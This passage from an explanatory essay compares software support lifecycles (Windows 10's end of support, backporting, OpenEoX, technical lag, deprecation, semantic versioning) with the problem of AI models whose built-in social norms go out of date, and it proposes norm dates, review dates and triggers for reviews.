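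Finally, the case rests on the assumption that the staff's majority view is the right standard. The owner might still prefer long service for a sensible reason, such as the two years it takes to train someone. The applicants might disagree with both the owner and the staff. The review would still be worthwhile, because the owner would be choosing the norm openly and could state it in the job advertisement.

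## Can software end-of-support practice be applied to norms?

For decades, software companies have announced how long they will maintain each version of a product, and customers plan around the date. A firm that reviews its recruitment assistant every year would be doing the same on a small scale. There is good evidence of how this practice works for security faults but almost none for norms, so the case for applying it to norms rests mostly on argument.

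### How software makers handle old versions

Supporting a version of a program mainly means fixing its faults, especially security flaws. Developers usually publish the support period in advance, and some versions get a longer one. Ordinary releases of Ubuntu, a widely used Linux-based operating system, normally get nine months of support, and its long-term support releases get five years.

Long-term support depends on a practice called backporting. Suppose the developers of a component fix a flaw in their newest version, which also has a different file format. A company that needs stability wants the fix but not the new format, so Ubuntu's staff copy only the fix into the old version, often by changing a few lines. The company's software otherwise behaves as before.

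Microsoft released Windows 10 in 2015 and stopped supporting it on 14 October 2025. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025*, computers running it keep working but no longer receive fixes or technical help. Owners can upgrade to Windows 11 for free if their computer meets the requirements.

Customers who aren't ready can buy more time. Microsoft's *Cost and coverage* lists a business price of $61 per computer for the first year of extended security updates. The price doubles each year, and the updates are available for at most three years, so the total is $427 per computer. A business that joins in the second year also has to pay for the first. Microsoft limits technical help to activating licences, installing the updates and dealing with problems they cause.

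### Did the deadline work?

Many people, but far from all, moved to Windows 11. CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026) cites figures from the web analytics company StatCounter that put Windows 10's share at 43.78% in September 2025 and 27.77% a year later. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) notes that StatCounter estimates shares from web visits, not by counting computers. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reports a lower share of 16.9% in July. The average Windows 10 device in that report had about three times as many known, unfixed vulnerabilities as a Windows 11 device.

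Some owners had little choice about staying on Windows 10. Sims, in *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027*, reports that about a billion PCs still ran it at the end of 2025, and that hundreds of millions of them didn't meet the requirements for Windows 11. For businesses, the rising price of staying may have prompted more moves than the deadline did. Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, attributes the recent moves mainly to that price, which reaches $122 per computer in the second year.

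Microsoft also postponed the end of extended Windows 10 updates for consumers from 13 October 2026 to 12 October 2027. It made the change in June 2026 by editing its documentation and adding a note to an old blog post, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives Windows 10 users an unexpected extra year* (2026). Bissett (2026) admits in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* that his own website, which exists to track such dates, left the old one on four pages for 76 days.

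### A common format for end dates

OASIS Open, a standards organisation, has a committee working on this problem. Its format, OpenEoX, would let makers publish end-of-support dates in a form that programs can read, so a company could check all its software automatically. OASIS Open (2025) announced a white paper on the format in April, with support from companies including Cisco, Microsoft and Red Hat.

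A year later, *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management* (Harband and Roguski, 2026) described OpenEoX as still in development. OpenEoX covers four dates: the first release, the last sale, the last security fix and the end of all support. The paper also describes a simpler standard, Common Lifecycle Enumeration, which a single volunteer can use to announce that one version has reached the end of its life. *A Well-Known URI for Software Lifecycle Status*, an IETF internet draft, proposes that every maker publish the status of its versions at the same place on its website.

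A common format would make end dates easier to find and keep consistent. It wouldn't make anyone act on them, and ignorance of the date was probably not the main reason most people kept Windows 10.

### Technical lag

Makers promise support periods, and researchers measure how far the software people actually run has fallen behind, which they call technical lag. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (Panter and Eisty, 2026), a review of 18 studies, credits the term to Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues. It lists several ways to measure lag, such as the time since a newer version appeared, the number of versions missed, and the number of known faults that an update would have removed.

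Software often relies on outdated components. In npm, the library of JavaScript packages, about one in four dependencies between packages pointed to an outdated version, and the typical lag was seven to nine months. Software built on other software can also inherit its lag. Among popular Docker images (ready-made software bundles) that were built on another image, nearly 70% had inherited an outdated parent, with a median lag of 5.63 months. A model fine-tuned today from a 2023 original inherits its parent's age in the same way, but its lag is several years.

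Developers often avoid updates because they fear breaking something and because testing is expensive, much like businesses that pin a model version. Delay can also be wise, as in 2024, when someone hid a backdoor in new versions of XZ Utils, a compression tool, and systems that had not yet updated escaped it. Panter and Eisty therefore want measures that separate deliberate caution from neglect.

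Lag can only be measured against an ideal version, and programmers don't agree on which version that is. In a small survey on slides from CHAOSS, a project that studies the health of open-source software, 14 of 17 respondents named the most stable version as an ideal one to depend on, and 9 named the latest. Normative staleness can also be defined as lag behind an ideal, if the ideal is the current norms of the people a system serves. But those norms have no published version to compare against, so the differences can't be counted as they can for software.

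Counting missed versions can also make abandoned software look up to date. If developers abandon a package, no new version appears, so anyone who has the last one seems fully current. *MALTA* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) scored 11,047 packages from Debian, another edition of Linux, mainly on whether programming work had slowed and how promptly maintainers handled proposed changes. Of the packages that looked low-risk by version count, 62.2% were high-risk by this score. These had gone an average of 2,019 days, or about five and a half years, without a recorded change.

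"High-risk" here means that a package shows signs of abandonment, not that anyone has found faults in it, and Panter and Eisty accept that some inactive packages may be finished. They also distinguish resolvable lag, which a user can remove by installing an available update, from terminal lag, for which no update exists. This distinction is still useful for models. If the maker of a fine-tuned model stops updating it, anyone running the last version has terminal lag, even though they are zero versions behind.

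### Agreed fixes and disputed norms

Installing security fixes automatically is usually sensible because nearly everyone who uses a component wants its flaws repaired. Updates to an assistant's norms may not have that agreement. If an assistant treats frequent job changes as disloyal, two employers may disagree about whether it should stop, and so may the managers and staff of one employer.

Deprecation in software libraries is a closer parallel to a change of norm, because it comes from a decision rather than the discovery of a fault. The developers of PyTorch, a library for building AI systems, decided that programmers should stop using the function torch.svd and use torch.linalg.svd instead. The old function keeps working for a while, so programmers can ignore the deprecation notice.

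Language models also suggest deprecated functions. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the functions GPT-3.5 predicted were deprecated. Models learn these functions from code that people wrote before the change, and keep suggesting them. Outdated norms are a close parallel, except that PyTorch's developers can publish each old name next to its replacement. Someone could perhaps write such a list for forms of address, but hardly for attitudes to loyalty or parenthood.

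### Patches and retraining

A patch to ordinary software usually changes a few lines of code, but retraining a model can change its behaviour everywhere, so a business that wants one new norm may have to accept many other changes. Model editing comes closest to a patch, because it alters a model's weights just enough to correct particular pieces of knowledge.

Lin and colleagues tested ten editing methods on three small coding models. They started with 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements, and collected cases in which each model suggested the old function. After editing, they checked whether the model gave the new function, whether it also did so in different code, and whether its answers to unrelated requests stayed the same. The most effective method did poorly at keeping unrelated answers the same. They then restricted its changes to the layers that mattered for the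 particular function but not for functions in general. This improved the result on unrelated requests by 46% to 79%, depending on the model, and kept most of the method's other strengths.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants narrow corrections, but changing one norm should also change some other answers. An assistant that stops assuming mothers will look after a sick child should probably also change its advice on business travel and promotion. Any such effect would be a fault when editing a function, but some are intended when editing a norm, and people may disagree about where they should stop.

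### Faults that nobody reports

Security researchers look for software flaws, companies often pay them for what they find, and a public catalogue gives each known flaw a number. Bissett cites a count of 966 fixes in Microsoft's monthly release for September 2026. There seems to be no comparable catalogue of outdated norms. People harmed by an outdated norm, such as applicants who don't get an interview, may not know that a model was involved.

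Unsupported software generally becomes more dangerous with age, because people continue to find flaws and nobody fixes them, but the gap between a frozen model's norms and its users' norms doesn't necessarily grow every year. An end-of-support date for norms would therefore be a reminder to check them, and wouldn't in itself mean that anything is wrong.

### What would a version number have to mean?

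Many software developers use semantic versioning, which gives each part of a version number such as 2.4.1 a fixed meaning. A change in the first number means that programs relying on the software may break, a change in the second means that features were added, and a change in the third means that the update contains only repairs.

Models have no such system. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and found 148 ways of naming them. Neither the name nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of the changes to weight files. Releases with a new major version number averaged 31 changes and those with a new minor number averaged 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that publishers often choose version numbers arbitrarily. Hugging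 Face has grown a great deal since then, so these figures may have changed.

Commercial providers do somewhat better, since all nine on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard put versions or dates in their model names.

Semantic versioning works because developers first declare which behaviour others may rely on. A version number for norms would need a similar declaration, which could be a published set of questions. For example, a developer could publish 200 questions about manners, advice and refusals, and raise the number whenever a new model answers more than 10 of them differently. The threshold couldn't be much lower, because some answers change by chance. In the study of yes-or-no moral questions described earlier, unchanged Claude models gave the same answers 97.5–98.8% of the time, which would mean about two to five different answers out of 200.

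A bank could use such a number to see that something had changed and that it should check the changes before switching. The number wouldn't show whether the new answers suited the bank's customers, and it wouldn't cover any norm that the questions left out. Two models that were equally out of date could also have the same number, so a date would have to accompany it.

### Five measures that could carry over

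The list below is a proposal that adapts software practice to norms. It is not an existing standard, and the costs are rough guesses.

| Measure | Who would do it | Likely cost | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm date: when the material for each training stage ends | Developers and fine-tuners, each for their own stage | Minutes, if they kept records | Partly; some developers publish a cutoff for pretraining |
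| Review date: when someone will next compare the system's norms with current ones | The deployer | An afternoon a year for a small firm | New York City's audits of hiring tools come close, but they look for bias and not for age |
| End-of-support notice | Whoever publishes the model or product | A few lines on a web page | Common for software and hosted models, but apparently not for norms |
| Long-term version: fixed weights, with maintained filters and instructions | The host or the integrator | Regular staff time, probably the most expensive measure | Partly; some app developers can update their prompts remotely |
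| Named triggers: events that require an early review | The deployer, perhaps with help from a trade association | Little until an event occurs | Apparently not for norms |

A notice could combine several of these. University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, End-of-life README Language for Open-Source Tools* provides a template for software projects, with an expected end date and the components that determined it. For the assistant of the hypothetical bank, a similar notice might read:

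```
Pretraining text ends:             1 January 2022
Post-training material ends:       1 January 2023
Instructions last rewritten:       1 January 2026
Next review of norms:              1 January 2027
Support ends:                      1 January 2029
Support covers: filters and instructions, not weights
```

People can easily misunderstand the word "support". A company that pays to keep Windows 10 supported gets security fixes but no new features. Likewise, a provider could keep a model's safety filters up to date for years without anyone reviewing how the model addresses customers.

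The bank could also publish these dates in a machine-readable form. OpenEoX's four dates concern sales and maintenance, so the norm dates would need additional fields. The simpler standard for lone maintainers would suit a volunteer who has stopped working on a fine-tuned model. Neither standard would help a hospital that runs a private copy and never checks for notices.

### A long-term version of a model

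For software, long-term support means keeping a version in use and backporting fixes to it. The equivalent for a model would be to keep the weights and put each change in norms into the filters or instructions around them. This would let the bank keep relying on its test results for most purposes while stopping the assistant from guessing a customer's title.

Lin and colleagues describe a method for handling deprecated functions that shows the drawbacks of correcting a model's output without changing the model. A filter checks each finished answer against a list of old functions. If it finds one, it inserts the replacement and has the model rewrite the rest. The user has to wait for the check, the rewriting takes more computing power, and the model still lacks information about how the new function works. A filter for norms might likewise replace an old-fashioned phrase but leave the assumption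 behind the advice unchanged.

Instructions also have limits. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, an intervention during use almost never changed leanings that every stage of training had reinforced. Thirty corrections of 40 words each would also add 1,200 words to every request, and some of them would eventually conflict with each other. A long-term version should therefore have its own end date.

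A host could copy Microsoft's pricing and charge more each year for an old snapshot. Businesses with a strong reason to keep the snapshot could pay, while those that had merely put off deciding whether to replace it would have a reason to decide. This would be hard on charities and small firms that can't afford to test a replacement. Nobody could charge for weights that a customer has already downloaded.

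### Which events should lead to a review?

A yearly review can miss a sudden change, so the deployer could decide in advance which events call for an earlier one. For the bank, these might be:

- a new law or court ruling on how banks treat customers
- new guidance from a professional or consumer body
- a repeated survey in which an answer has moved by more than the sampling error since the last review
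- three complaints about the same kind of remark within three months
- the launch of the assistant in another country

The survey condition would rarely be met at short notice, because most opinions change by less than the sampling error over a short period. The complaints condition would work better for forms of address, which customers see, than for decisions they never hear about.

Listing an event does little unless a named person must respond to it by a set date. Laboratories were slow to adopt the new kidney equation even though two respected medical bodies had recommended it. The bank might require its head of customer service to test the assistant within 60 days of any event on the list, and to record the result even if nothing needs to change.
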